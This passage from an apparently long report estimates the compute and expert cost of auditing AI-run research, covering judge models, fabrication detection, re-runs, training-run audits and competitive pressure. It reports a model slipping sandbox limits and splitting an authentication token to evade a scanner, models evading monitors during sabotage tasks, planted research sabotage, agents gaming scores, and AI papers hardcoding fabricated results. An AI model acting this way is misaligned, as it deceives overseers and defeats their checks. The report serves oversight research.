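where *p_R* and *p_W* are the prices per million tokens. This is the *m* in the formula for the oversight tax.

Suppose a trace contains two million tokens, and the reviewer reads it twice and writes 50,000 tokens each time. In late 2025 Anthropic charged $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written for Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, and $1 and $5 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. At those prices the review costs $22.50 with Opus and $4.50 with Haiku. With a model ten times as expensive as Opus, it would cost $225, close to the $200 allowed for a $10,000 project in the earlier example.

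A thorough review takes more reading than this, because a reviewer looking for many different flaws has to go back to the same files many times. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) measured how much more when they built *PaperBench*, an OpenAI benchmark in which AI agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers by writing all the code from scratch. To grade the attempts, they worked with an author of each paper to write a rubric, a list of small requirements that an attempt either meets or fails. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 requirements, an average of 416 per paper. Grading a single attempt by hand took an expert tens of hours. At $150 an hour, 20 hours would cost $3,000.

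The automated judge takes the requirements one at a time. For each one, a model reads the paper, the whole rubric and the ten most relevant files in the attempt, roughly 120,000 tokens in all. Over a whole attempt, it reads about 50 million tokens and writes about two million. The number of requirements therefore affects the price more than the length of the trace does. These tokens would cost $300 at the Opus prices above and $60 at the Haiku prices.

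Starace and colleagues tested several models as the judge on attempts that experts had already graded. They measured agreement with the experts by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines how often the judge's verdicts are right with how many of the correct verdicts it finds.

| Model used as judge (2025) | Cost per attempt | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | $0 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $8 | 0.59 |
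| o3-mini | $66 | 0.83 |
| o1-mini | $72 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | $120 | 0.73 |
| o1 | $830 | 0.84 |

The most expensive judge cost more than twelve times as much as o3-mini and was hardly any better. However, a laboratory that chose GPT-4o-mini as its trusted model because it was the weakest on the list would have got a judge only a little better than guessing. A laboratory therefore can't rely on price to choose a judge and needs to test each candidate on work that experts have already graded.

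The o3-mini judge costs $66, about 2% as much as 20 hours of an expert's time. But it disagrees with the experts on about 17% of the requirements, or roughly 70 in an average rubric. Many of these errors cancel out in a benchmark score, whereas an audit's conclusion may depend on a single requirement.

The $66 also excludes the cost of writing the rubric, which took an expert several full days. Three eight-hour days at $150 an hour would add $3,600. A benchmark can spread that cost over hundreds of attempts at the same paper, but most of a laboratory's research projects are one of a kind. Without a rubric, the model has to decide what to check, and PaperBench did not test how well it does that.

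### Reading the code as well as the paper

A reviewer can save tokens by reading only the report, but it then misses most of the mismatches between the report and the code. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues examined 144 AI-written papers with accompanying code. A coding agent listed every reported number and figure as a separate claim, compared each claim with the code and logs, and ran the code if that comparison didn't settle the question. Chen and colleagues call any mismatch a "fabrication", whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

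AI reviewers had already assessed some of the papers for Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for research with an AI as the main author. Chen and colleagues found 1,027 fabrications in 38 of these papers, and the AI reviewers had raised concerns about only 13.8% of the fabrications. Of the reviewers' findings, 63.3% rested on contradictions within the paper and 4.1% on a mismatch with the code.

Chen and colleagues ran two coding agents on the same 30 papers and had experts check every fabrication the agents reported. The experts confirmed 142 of the 144 reported by Anthropic's Claude Code and 270 of the 337 reported by OpenAI's Codex. Chen and colleagues used Claude Code for the full study because so few of its reports were false alarms.

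The study did not measure Claude Code's catch rate, since finding every fabrication by hand would take too much labour, but Codex's results suggest an upper limit of 53%. If the two agents worked from similar lists of claims, Claude Code found 142 of at least 270 real fabrications. Running both agents would find more, but it would take about twice the compute and give the experts 69 false alarms to dismiss instead of two. The study reports no cost per paper to compare with PaperBench's $66.

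Model review can also be expensive compared with the research. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called The AI Scientist produced papers for about $15 each. A $66 review of such a paper would be an oversight tax of 440% before any expert looked at it. PaperBench's own attempts with o1 cost about $400 each in model usage, so the same review would add 16.5%. A laboratory that generates a lot of cheap research would have to use a shorter review for most of it.

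Kong and colleagues also describe FARS, a system that used 11.4 billion tokens to write 100 papers, or 114 million per paper. Reading 114 million tokens once would cost $570 at the Opus price. The record a reviewer needs to read is probably much shorter, because the token count includes the agent's earlier work again each time the agent rereads it.

### What developers disclose about monitoring their agents

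The developers with the most agents to check have published little about how much compute the checks use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a monitor for a model that can work on its own for very long periods. The company had paused internal use of the model after the model got around restrictions on its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and posted results on a public website. In another case, after a scanner blocked the model's use of an authentication token, the model split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while the program was running.

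Each of these steps might pass a check that looks at one action at a time, so the new monitor reads the whole sequence. If it finds signs that the model is bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI tested the safeguards by replaying a small set of earlier cases, they caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been tuning it to interrupt people less often. The post doesn't state what share of sessions the monitor covers, how many alerts people receive or how much compute it uses.

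Reading whole sequences can cost far more than reading single actions. Suppose an agent produces two million tokens, and a monitor checks it after every 100,000. If the monitor reads only the new text each time, it reads two million tokens, which costs $10 at $5 per million. If it rereads everything from the beginning each time, it reads 21 million, which costs $105, and doubling the length of the project would roughly quadruple the bill. A developer can reduce this cost by storing the earlier text in processed form or having the monitor work from a summary, but a summary may leave out a detail the monitor needs.

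By September OpenAI had expanded its monitoring. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the company monitors all external use of the model with tools, "with significant compute cost", but gives no figure. The system resembles OpenAI's internal one, which covers full sequences of actions and the model's written reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could sometimes evade the internal monitors when asked to carry out certain sabotage tasks, so monitoring all activity does not guarantee catching every problem.

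After finding that its models had reached the internet during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for other cases. To limit how much Claude had to read, it first scanned the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed only the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged, or 1.9% of the total. The search found the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that the scan did not discard important cases.

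In PaperBench, Starace and colleagues used a similar filter, a simple program that searched the agents' logs for forbidden websites. People examined the matches and disqualified ten of 646 runs. Such filters work because the forbidden behaviour leaves a recognisable string of text. Bad experiments leave no such string, so a laboratory that wants to find them has to run a model over much more of the record.

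Monitoring can also delay training. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, partly to extend its monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a pause of several weeks in the training environments it considered riskier. Some environments stayed closed longer because people still had to review them by hand. Neither company has said how much its delay cost, but two idle weeks for a frontier training programme may well cost more than the monitor.

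### Five ways to repeat an experiment

A model that reads a trace can flag a result that looks wrong, but sometimes only a new run can show whether it is. The table lists the main kinds of re-run, roughly in order of increasing cost for the same project, including expert time.

| Re-run | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Execute the supplied code | Missing files, crashes, numbers the code never produced | Flawed code that gives the same wrong answer each time |
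| Repeat with new random seeds | Lucky runs and results picked from many attempts | Errors that affect every run |
| Run a smaller version | Many bugs, and effects that disappear under slightly different conditions | Anything that happens only at full size |
| Replicate independently from the written question | Poor design and hidden choices in the original code | Mistakes that both researchers make |
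| Repeat a large training run in full | Undisclosed changes to the run, and whether the outcome depends on chance | A badly chosen question, or faults in the training data |

The order of checks by compute can change when an experiment is huge. Running a smaller version uses much less compute than running the original code, but someone has to redesign the experiment and judge whether the result carries over to the full-size one.

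Running the supplied code can take very little compute. In PaperBench, the agents had to supply a script that produced their results, and the researchers ran it on a fresh machine. The scripts took an average of 5.5 minutes, whereas the agents had up to 12 hours for each attempt. Those agents had completed only a small part of each paper, so the scripts for a finished project would take longer. But the auditor doesn't have to repeat the many experiments that an agent usually runs and later abandons.

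Grading code without running it saves money but loses a lot of information. Starace and colleagues offer a version of the benchmark that works this way. It needs no expensive processors to run the code and cuts the price of grading from $66 to about $10. But o1's scores on this version correlated at only 0.48 with its scores on the full benchmark, so code that looks right is weak evidence that running it will produce the results. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) nevertheless used the cheaper version because the full one takes so much computing and time.

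In the study by Chen and colleagues, however, reading logs and files exposed far more wrong results than re-running code did. Across the 144 papers, their agent classified 1,479 claims as fabricated. The reported result itself was wrong in only 206 of these. About 177 of the 206 contradicted a log or file already in the project, and about 21 contradicted the result of running the code again. The agent ran code only when reading had not settled a question, so the comparison understates what re-runs could find alone. It still suggests reading the logs before re-running code.

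Most of the fabrications were in the experiment, where the code did something other than what the paper described. In 44.6% of these cases, the code used a fixed or simulated value in place of part of the experiment. One paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, give or take 4.5 points, but its code set the rate to 0.85 and added random noise. Re-running that code would give about 85% every time, and changing the random seed would produce a believable spread, so both checks would support a result that no experiment had produced.

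The agent verified half of the 6,978 claims and could not settle 28.8%, because the project lacked the necessary code, the available evidence was insufficient, or the experiment took too long to repeat. It could not settle 68.5% of the claims in the accepted conference papers, but it verified 97.9% of those in the papers by FARS, the most recent system in the study. More compute would not have helped where the code was missing. A laboratory can prevent many of these unsettled claims by requiring its agents to submit runnable code and the files behind every figure.

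### New seeds and smaller experiments

Random seeds affect a model's starting values, the order of its training data and other random choices. If an agent tries many settings and reports the best one, the result may be due to luck. If none of 20 settings has an effect and each has a 5% chance of appearing to work, the chance that at least one will appear to work is 64%. Rerunning the reported setting once with a new seed would expose the mistake 95% of the time.

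Smaller differences take more runs to confirm. Suppose a new method scores one point higher than the old one, and each method's score typically varies by one point from seed to seed. With *k* runs of each method, the uncertainty in the difference is about 1.4/√*k* points. Eight runs of each method, 16 in total, reduce it to half a point, which is half the reported gain. Halving the uncertainty again would take 64 runs in total, which is affordable at $20 per run but not at $20,000.

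Auditors can instead reduce the compute each run needs by shrinking the experiment. The compute needed to train a language model grows roughly with the size of the model multiplied by the amount of training data, so cutting both to a tenth cuts the compute to about 1%. If the small version fails in the same way as a broken full-sized version would, the auditor has found the problem without paying for a full-sized run.

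A different result can be hard to interpret. In the Redwood study, the saboteur weakened an effect by training on 10,000 samples instead of 20,000. An auditor who cut the data further to save compute would see an even weaker effect and might take that as confirmation of the sabotaged result. Running the experiment at several sizes is more informative than one small run because it shows whether the effect grows, but it cannot rule out a behaviour that appears only in larger models.

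### Independent replication

All of these re-runs start from the original researcher's code or plan. In an independent replication, someone else designs the experiment again from the written question. In the case where the original researcher omitted prefilling, a second researcher might think to use it and find that the attack works after all.

PaperBench gives a price for similar work, although its agents started from the finished paper, which described the methods to use and the results to expect. A 12-hour attempt at one paper by an agent running o1 cost about $400, plus $66 for grading, so attempting and grading all 20 papers would cost about $9,300. The o1 agent met 24.4% of the requirements, weighted by importance, compared with 21.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best score in the main experiment.

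Starace and colleagues also recruited people who had or were pursuing a doctorate in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. At $150 an hour, 48 hours would cost $7,200, though experiments ran unattended for some of that time. The agent was much cheaper, but neither it nor the people reproduced half of the work.

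These scores come from early 2025, and current models would almost certainly do better. A more recent test gives an idea of the price when agents have no finished paper to follow. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions and $3,000 of model usage each, and the original researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. An auditor who had used those papers as replications would have needed experts to find out that the replications were weaker than the original research.

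A failed replication is therefore much weaker evidence than a successful one. Suppose 10% of a laboratory's results are wrong, and a replicator confirms 40% of the correct results and, by making the same mistakes, 5% of the wrong ones. If a replication fails, the probability that the original is wrong rises only from 10% to 15%. If the replication succeeds, that probability falls to about 1.4%. At these invented rates, the laboratory has to investigate every failure to find out whether the original result or the replication was wrong. That investigation takes expert hours, which the $466 per paper does not include.

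Human replication is slower and more expensive, especially in the laboratory sciences. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out in 2013 to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. When it ended in 2021, it had completed 50 experiments from 23 papers and spent about $2 million, or around $40,000 per completed experiment. The effects it measured were typically 85% smaller than the original ones. The papers described none of the 193 experiments fully enough for the replicators to design a repeat without asking the original authors.

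Cancer experiments need cells, animals and months of waiting, so $40,000 is a poor estimate for repeating an experiment on a language model. The problem of missing descriptions is more relevant here. A complete research trace avoids much of that problem, but an auditor who uses it to fill in a missing detail may also copy a mistake from the original, making the replication less independent.

### Training runs too large to repeat

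Laboratories rarely repeat their largest training runs, because a second run would use as much compute as the first and occupy the same processors for weeks or months. It also might not produce an identical model, because processors can add numbers in a different order each time, and the rounding differences build up.

An auditor can repeat randomly chosen parts of a training run instead of the whole run. During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model and everything else needed to resume training. The auditor picks a segment between two checkpoints, loads the first, trains on the recorded data with the recorded settings, and compares the result with the second. If the two agree apart from rounding differences, that segment happened as recorded. Researchers call the general approach proof of learning, after a 2021 paper by Jia and colleagues. Their method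 gives priority to the steps where the model changed most, since those had the greatest effect on the result.

If a run has *N* segments of equal length and the auditor repeats *s* of them, the check takes *s*/*N* of the original compute. As with random audits of projects, if someone tampered with 5% of the segments, repeating 45 chosen at random gives a 90% chance of including at least one bad segment. With 1,000 segments, that takes 4.5% of the original compute, or $2.25 million for a $50 million run. With 10,000 shorter segments, it takes 0.45%, or $225,000. More frequent checkpoints make the check cheaper because the auditor can test more places with the same compute.

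Saving compute this way requires more storage. A checkpoint for a model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 1.2 terabytes at 12 bytes per parameter, so 1,000 checkpoints take up 1.2 petabytes. At $20 per terabyte a month, storing them costs $24,000 a month. Storing 10,000 would cost $240,000 a month, and storage could soon cost more than the processors used for the check. One compromise is to keep a few thousand checkpoints until the audit is over and then delete most of them.

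The laboratory also has to finalize the record before anyone knows which segments the auditor will choose, for example by storing a short digital fingerprint of every checkpoint and batch of data where the training agents cannot change it. Otherwise an agent with access to the files could replace a suspicious checkpoint after learning the auditor's choice. The auditor also needs the original software and similar processors, because a different setup can produce larger rounding differences. If the auditor tolerates too large a difference, a saboteur can make many small changes that each pass.

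Repeating randomly chosen segments is unlikely to catch tampering confined to a short part of the run. If only one segment in 1,000 is affected, repeating 45 gives a 4.5% chance of selecting it, and a 90% chance would take 90% of the original compute. The auditor can improve the odds by always checking the last segments, where the effects of a little extra training would survive, and any others in which the model changed unusually fast. The remaining random checks would mainly serve to catch changes spread over more of the run.

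Even if every segment matched perfectly, the auditor would establish only that the developer trained the model as recorded, on the recorded data. If the training set contains the harmless-looking data from the earlier example, the auditor will train on them too and reproduce the same checkpoints, including the hidden behaviour.

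## A worked estimate for one laboratory

Suppose a laboratory's agents finish 1,000 projects a month at $5,000 each, for a total of $5 million a month, and the experts who audit the research cost $150 an hour. Every input is an assumption, but published figures give some idea of whether the wage and the project cost are reasonable.

### The wage and the project cost

For *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid people with at least a year's experience in AI safety $150 an hour to suggest ways of training models out of faults such as deception. METR (2026) paid experienced programmers the same rate in a study of how AI tools affect their speed. When it cut the rate to $50 for a second study, more programmers declined to take part or held back some of their tasks. METR thinks the lower pay probably contributed, although the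 main reason was that people did not want to work without AI. These fees were for short pieces of work. A laboratory also pays for an employee's benefits and loses the research that person would otherwise have done, so $150 an hour may well underestimate the cost of an employee's time.

Project costs vary much more. *AppliedScientist* (2026) reports that having agents revise one paper cost about $65, including new experiments and five rounds of AI review. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, agents spent a total of 800 hours on the single problem of how to train a strong model well when only a weaker model supervises it. Model usage and training together cost about $18,000.

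The $5,000 figure lies between the two, but it also depends on what counts as a project. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had five agents work on each fault for up to 48 hours. Model usage cost about $4 per agent-hour, or at most $960 per fault. But the agents tried roughly 150 training methods for each fault, so each method cost about $6, excluding processors. If a laboratory counted every method as a project, even a 90-minute audit, at $225, would cost far more than the research.

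### Three audit programmes

The first four rows of the table are assumptions, and the others follow from them.

| Each month | Light | Middle | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of projects that experts audit | 2% | 10% | 100% |
| Expert hours per audit | 1.5 | 1.5 | 40 |
| Re-run of each audited project | none | full | full |
| Model review of every project | none | $50 | none |
| Expert hours | 30 | 150 | 40,000 |
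| Cost of expert time | $4,500 | $22,500 | $6,000,000 |
| Cost of re-runs | $0 | $500,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Cost of model review | $0 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Total cost | $4,500 | $572,500 | $11,000,000 |
| Oversight tax | 0.09% | 11.45% | 220% |

For the middle programme, the formula gives $50 + 0.1 × ($225 + $5,000), or $572.50 per project. The full programme needs 250 full-time experts, if each works 160 hours a month. Each of its audits takes 40 hours, which is close to the 45 hours one team spent trying to reproduce a single social-science paper and more than the 33 hours of expert time that $5,000 could have bought in the first place.

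The 90 minutes exclude writing time, as in the Redwood study, where auditors had up to 45 minutes to write each of three reports. An auditor who used all of that time would spend 3.75 hours per project, raising the light tax to 0.23% and the middle tax to 12.1%.

The estimate for re-runs is probably too high, because it sets the cost of repeating an experiment equal to the cost of the whole project. This is nearly right when experiments account for most of the spending. In *MatHarness* (2026), a system for computational materials science, one project used somewhere between 100 and 1,000 hours of processor time on simulations, while all its model usage, including audits of individual steps, cost a few tens of dollars at most. In *AppliedScientist*, most of the $65 went to the model that planned and carried out the work, so rerunning the finished code would cost much less than the project did.

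### What the programmes would find

Auditors in the Redwood study fully identified a planted flaw 17% of the time. At that rate, the light programme identifies a given flaw about 0.3% of the time (2% × 17%), and the expert audits in the middle programme identify it 1.7% of the time. If ten projects a month each contain one planted flaw, the light programme will identify one about every two and a half years, and the middle programme's expert audits about every six months.

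The 17% is only a rough guide, because it is an average over 33 very different flaws that one researcher planted. Sixteen of them were not even partly identified by any human auditor, and only two were fully identified by a majority of auditors. One of those two was a learning rate (the setting for how far each training step changes a model) that was much too low. Shenoy and colleagues think auditors probably found it because the saboteur slipped up by trying other learning rates late in the project, which noticeably improved the results. Without that flaw, the average falls to 15%. A more careful saboteur could leave mostly flaws of the kind nobody found, and the light programme would then find almost nothing. Experts who already know the laboratory's code might do better than the study's auditors.

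The rate is also per flaw rather than per project. Auditors fully identified at least one major flaw in 31% of their audits of sabotaged projects, so the light programme has about a 0.6% chance of doing so for a given sabotaged project.

Model review could find far more, because it covers every project. If a $50 review did as well as Claude Fable 5.1 did in the same study (32%), it would identify about three of the ten flaws each month for $50,000, while the expert audits and re-runs cost $522,500. But the study does not report what its AI audits cost, and $50 may not pay for one of its two procedures, which was elaborate. In that procedure, one agent planned the experiment before reading the code and then compared its plan with what the researcher had done. Others imagined how they would have sabotaged the project, listed what was missing, or searched the code for specific attacks. Another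 agent discarded flaws too small to change the conclusion, and further agents checked the rest.

Acting on the reviews also takes expert time. The instructions required exactly five proposed fixes per project, even if the model thought the research was honest. Across the nine models, only 191 of 1,067 suggestions about sabotaged projects matched a planted flaw. Five suggestions for each of 1,000 projects would come to 5,000 a month. Testing each for half an hour would take 2,500 expert hours, almost 17 times as many as the middle programme provides. The models' confidence was a weak guide to which suggestions were right, so a laboratory could not rely on it to choose which ones to test.

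It is harder to estimate what the re-runs would add, because the 17% already includes whatever the Redwood auditors learned from running experiments. In the 93 audits for which they described their methods, auditors ran checks or reanalysed data in 51 but started a new long experiment in only eight. Auditors who spent more on experiments identified slightly more of the major flaws (a correlation of about 0.18), but they chose what to run, so this is weak evidence about the value of a compulsory re-run.

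Re-running a badly designed experiment cannot expose the flaws in its design, but an independent attempt might. Shenoy and colleagues suggest having a weaker model try the experiment without seeing the original results, although they did not test what this would find or cost. They also cite work by Libon and colleagues in which monitors detected more sabotage when they could run and probe what an agent had built, but still missed some attacks.

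### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows the new oversight tax.

| Change | Light | Middle | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.09% | 11.45% | 220% |
| A project costs $500 to generate | 0.9% | 24.5% | 1,300% |
| Experts cost $300 an hour, or each audit takes twice as long | 0.18% | 11.9% | 340% |
| Auditors re-run only a fifth of each experiment | 0.09% | 3.45% | 140% |
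| Model review costs $200 per project | 0.09% | 14.45% | 220% |
| Experts audit twice as many projects | 0.18% | 21.9% | not possible |

Cheaper research raises the tax in all three programmes, as in the earlier example, but the bill stays at $4,500 for the light programme and falls to $122,500 for the middle one and $6.5 million for the full one. The laboratory may, however, spend the saving on more research. If it still spent $5 million a month, it would have 10,000 projects to check, and the full programme would cost $65 million and need 2,500 experts.

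Expert time is the light programme's only cost, so its tax rises in proportion to the audit fraction, the hours and the wage. Doubling any one of these would add little to the laboratory's expenses. The audit fraction matters most, because 98% of projects get no check.

In the middle programme, re-runs account for 87% of the cost, and doubling the wage adds less than half a percentage point to the tax. The laboratory can therefore save the most by repeating only part of each experiment. But if generation costs $500, model review and the re-runs each cost $50,000, and a cheaper reviewer would save as much as partial re-runs.

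The hours per audit matter most in the full programme. Expert time makes up 55% of the programme's cost when a project costs $5,000, and 92% when a project costs $500.

### Auditing only the results that decisions rest on

If the laboratory bases decisions on only 50 of the 1,000 projects, it can audit those 50 at the full standard. This takes 2,000 expert hours, or 12.5 full-time experts, and costs $550,000: $300,000 for expert time and $250,000 for re-runs. The tax is 11%, slightly less than in the middle programme, but the audits take 13 times as many expert hours. If each project cost $500 to generate, the 50 audits would cost $325,000, a tax of 65%.

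Every decisive project then gets 40 hours of an expert's time, whereas in the middle programme it has a one-in-ten chance of getting 90 minutes. Nobody has yet measured what share of flaws a 40-hour audit of AI research finds. If the share were 50%, that would also be the chance of finding a given flaw in a decisive project, compared with 1.7% for the middle programme's experts.

A laboratory with less money can still gain by choosing what to audit. If the light programme's 20 audits all went to the 50 decisive projects, the chance of finding a given flaw in one of those projects would rise from 0.3% to 6.8% at the same cost. Giving each decisive project three separate 90-minute audits would take 225 hours and cost $33,750, a tax of less than 0.7%. In the Redwood study, three such audits together scored 45% on major flaws, though only if someone could pick out the correct diagnoses.

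Automated research can produce many results, very few of which matter afterwards. The agents in the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner wrote up 1,601 training methods, and the researchers reported one winner for each of ten faults. A model monitor caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, none of which was among the ten winners. Most often the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Auditing every method at 40 hours each would take about 64,000 expert hours, while auditing only the ten winners would take 400. But the agents could read one another's results, so an unaudited false result might still have influenced the search.

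The same problem can raise the cost of auditing the 50 decisive projects. If each relied on two unchecked earlier results, the laboratory would need 150 full audits. These would take 6,000 hours and cost $1.65 million, a tax of 33%.

### When the experts run out before the money

Suppose the laboratory has ten people qualified to audit its research, and each can spend a quarter of their time on audits. That gives 400 hours a month, which is plenty for the light programme.

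The middle programme's 150 hours also fit, but they don't include following up false alarms. If the auditors flag 35% of sound projects, as the Redwood auditors did at the 50% threshold, their 100 audits will produce up to 35 false alarms. At ten hours each, following them up would take another 350 hours and bring the total to 500. The extra time would cost only $52,500, about one percentage point of tax, but the laboratory does not have the people to do the work. If model review wrongly flagged another 50 projects, the total would reach 1,000 hours.

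The full programme takes 100 times the available hours, and auditing only the 50 decisive projects still takes five times. The laboratory might be willing to pay $550,000 to protect its main decisions, but it would first have to find the equivalent of ten more full-time experts.

Hiring on that scale would be difficult. The middle programme needs about as many audits each month as the Redwood study's 25 auditors completed in total. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) reports that a single research system, FARS, wrote 166 papers in about 417 hours. The paper treats this output as a case where people must choose what experts review. At 40 hours per paper, auditing everything at the rate FARS produced it would take about 67 full-time experts.

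Anthropic concluded from its $18,000 project that designing evaluations is replacing proposing and carrying out ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research. Designing evaluations requires much of the same expertise as auditing, so a laboratory that moves its experts into auditing may also slow the research that most needs them.

Agents could take over some of the expert hours. At the $4 an hour that Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid for model usage, 40 agent-hours cost $160, compared with $6,000 for 40 expert hours. Giving all 1,000 projects 40 agent-hours each would cost $160,000 before any re-runs, a tax of 3.2%. An agent may find more or less in an hour than a person does. If agents wrongly flagged even 5% of the projects, experts would need 500 hours to follow up those flags, which is more than the laboratory has.

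## Whether competing developers would pay

The three audit programmes in the worked estimate cost from 0.09% to 220% as much as the research they check. A laboratory without rivals could weigh that cost against the damage a false result might do, but the largest developers have rivals, and any money and weeks a developer spends on checking are not available for its next model.

### Spending a limited safety budget

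*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (Shlegeris, 2026) describes a developer with a limited *safety budget*, the amount of speed, money or usefulness it will give up for safety. Someone who wants more safety can look for techniques that achieve more for the same sacrifice, or try to persuade the developer to sacrifice more. A cheaper auditing method would be an example of the first approach.

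Shlegeris, who works at Redwood Research, describes two kinds of developer. The *rushed reasonable developer* agrees with safety-minded people about the risks but can't take its time, perhaps because a competitor is a year behind and the developer thinks letting that competitor catch up would be disastrous. Such a developer buys whatever reduces risk most for the cost. In the worked estimate, it would pay $33,750 for three short audits of every decisive project long before it paid $500,000 to re-run 100 ordinary ones.

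This developer's budget grows if it pulls further ahead, because extra speed is then worth less to it. It also grows if the developer learns that its models are more dangerous than it thought, and an audit that exposed sabotage would be evidence of that. But the light programme would identify a given flaw so rarely that the developer might never see the evidence that would persuade it to pay for better audits.

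Shlegeris calls the other case *limited political will*, where the developer cares much less about the risk but people who do care have some influence over the developer. For instance, employees may threaten to quit, and the developer may agree to changes up to a certain total cost. If the employees choose the changes, they will pick the ones they think achieve most, and because they work there, they can see whether the company keeps its word. The developer therefore still spends its small budget well.

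Pressure from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff is less reliable, because a developer will do whatever satisfies the people applying it. Outside risk assessors must justify their conclusions to an audience, so they concentrate on what they can explain. "Experts audited 10% of our projects" is easy to publish and fairly easy to confirm, but a laboratory can reach 10% by spending an hour on each of its simplest projects. Spending forty hours on each of the few results behind a release would probably do more good, but the figure would be less impressive, and outsiders could confirm it only if the laboratory told them which results those were. Shlegeris worries that outside pressure can end in "safety theater".

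He therefore especially values techniques that still work when the company using them is not very sincere. That is one reason he has favoured AI control, which he thinks outsiders can evaluate more robustly than they can evaluate alignment. Audits could have the same advantage if an outsider planted the flaws and counted how many the laboratory's auditors found.

### Which costs hurt in a market

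How much overhead a company with competitors can tolerate depends on what the overhead affects. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) divides the overhead of aligning an AI system into a *performance tax*, which makes the finished model worse or more expensive to run; a *development tax* of effort and expense; and a *time-to-deployment tax* of delay. Because customers can easily switch between companies' models, Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. For example, OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with more conservative safeguards than its rivals used, and the rivals' products gained wider adoption. Leike noted that the products also differed in other ways.

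Auditing research makes a model more expensive to develop, though no worse once finished, and causes delay whenever somebody has to wait for the verdict. The delay may be the bigger problem. The ten experts in the worked estimate, auditing part-time, would need five months to give each decisive project a 40-hour audit. A developer that releases a new model every few months would be reluctant to wait that long, even if it could easily afford the $300,000 in expert time.

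Leike also argued that automated alignment research can bear a much higher tax than a commercial product, because it does not have to win customers. If this research costs 1% as much as developing the new model, a 1,000% tax raises that to only 11%. The full audit programme's 220% tax would raise it to 3.2%. If safety research took 6% of the budget, its share of Anthropic's research compute in one sample week, the 220% tax would raise that to about 19%.

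That is a strong argument for checking safety research thoroughly, but it does not extend to capability research. A laboratory that checked everything to the full standard would more than triple its research costs. Leike's argument also does not remove the delay. If alignment research falls behind, he wrote, somebody has to slow or pause the rest of AI development, which he considered a very hard coordination problem.

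### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of that problem, in which *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

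Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. Against that, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it is now ε more likely to cause a disaster. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

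**s = μ / (en)**

or full safety if the result is above 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ = 1.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
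|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

This race is more dangerous when there are more teams and when there is more enmity between them. It is also more dangerous when teams know about capabilities than when they know nothing about them. When all capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival cuts its safety until the rival would gain nothing by cutting further.

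For audits, the important quantity is μ, the spread in capabilities divided by the cost of full safety, which is large when precautions are cheap. Suppose there are five teams with *e* = 1, and full safety costs a tenth of the spread, so that μ = 10. The chance of disaster falls to zero if nobody knows any team's capability and to about 0.5% if each team knows only its own, but it is still 22% if everyone knows them all. Developers publish benchmark scores and release dates, so they are probably closest to the last case. In the model, then, teams may skimp on even a cheap precaution when they know that the leaders are nearly level.

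However, the model has a single race with a single winner, and teams can't revise their choices after seeing what happens. Real developers release one AI system after another and can change course after an incident. The model also treats safety only as lost speed, but an audit that catches a mistake before a team wastes a month on it would help the team win.

### Safety cases on short timelines

Greenblatt (2025), in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, applies the competitive argument to a much more demanding standard than a research audit. A *high-assurance safety case* is a structured, auditable argument that a company's AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. Greenblatt suggests a threshold of less than 0.25% total risk over the company's lifetime. If a leading company builds AI that outperforms top human experts within four years, he puts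 the chance that it will succeed in making such a case below 20%.

Greenblatt's reasoning is partly technical. The company would have to protect its models from the most capable national intelligence services and also rule out *scheming*, in which a model conceals its aims. Even if all the evidence looked favourable, he could imagine lowering his estimate of the chance of scheming only to about 3%. The company would then need a further argument to cut the risk to less than a tenth of that.

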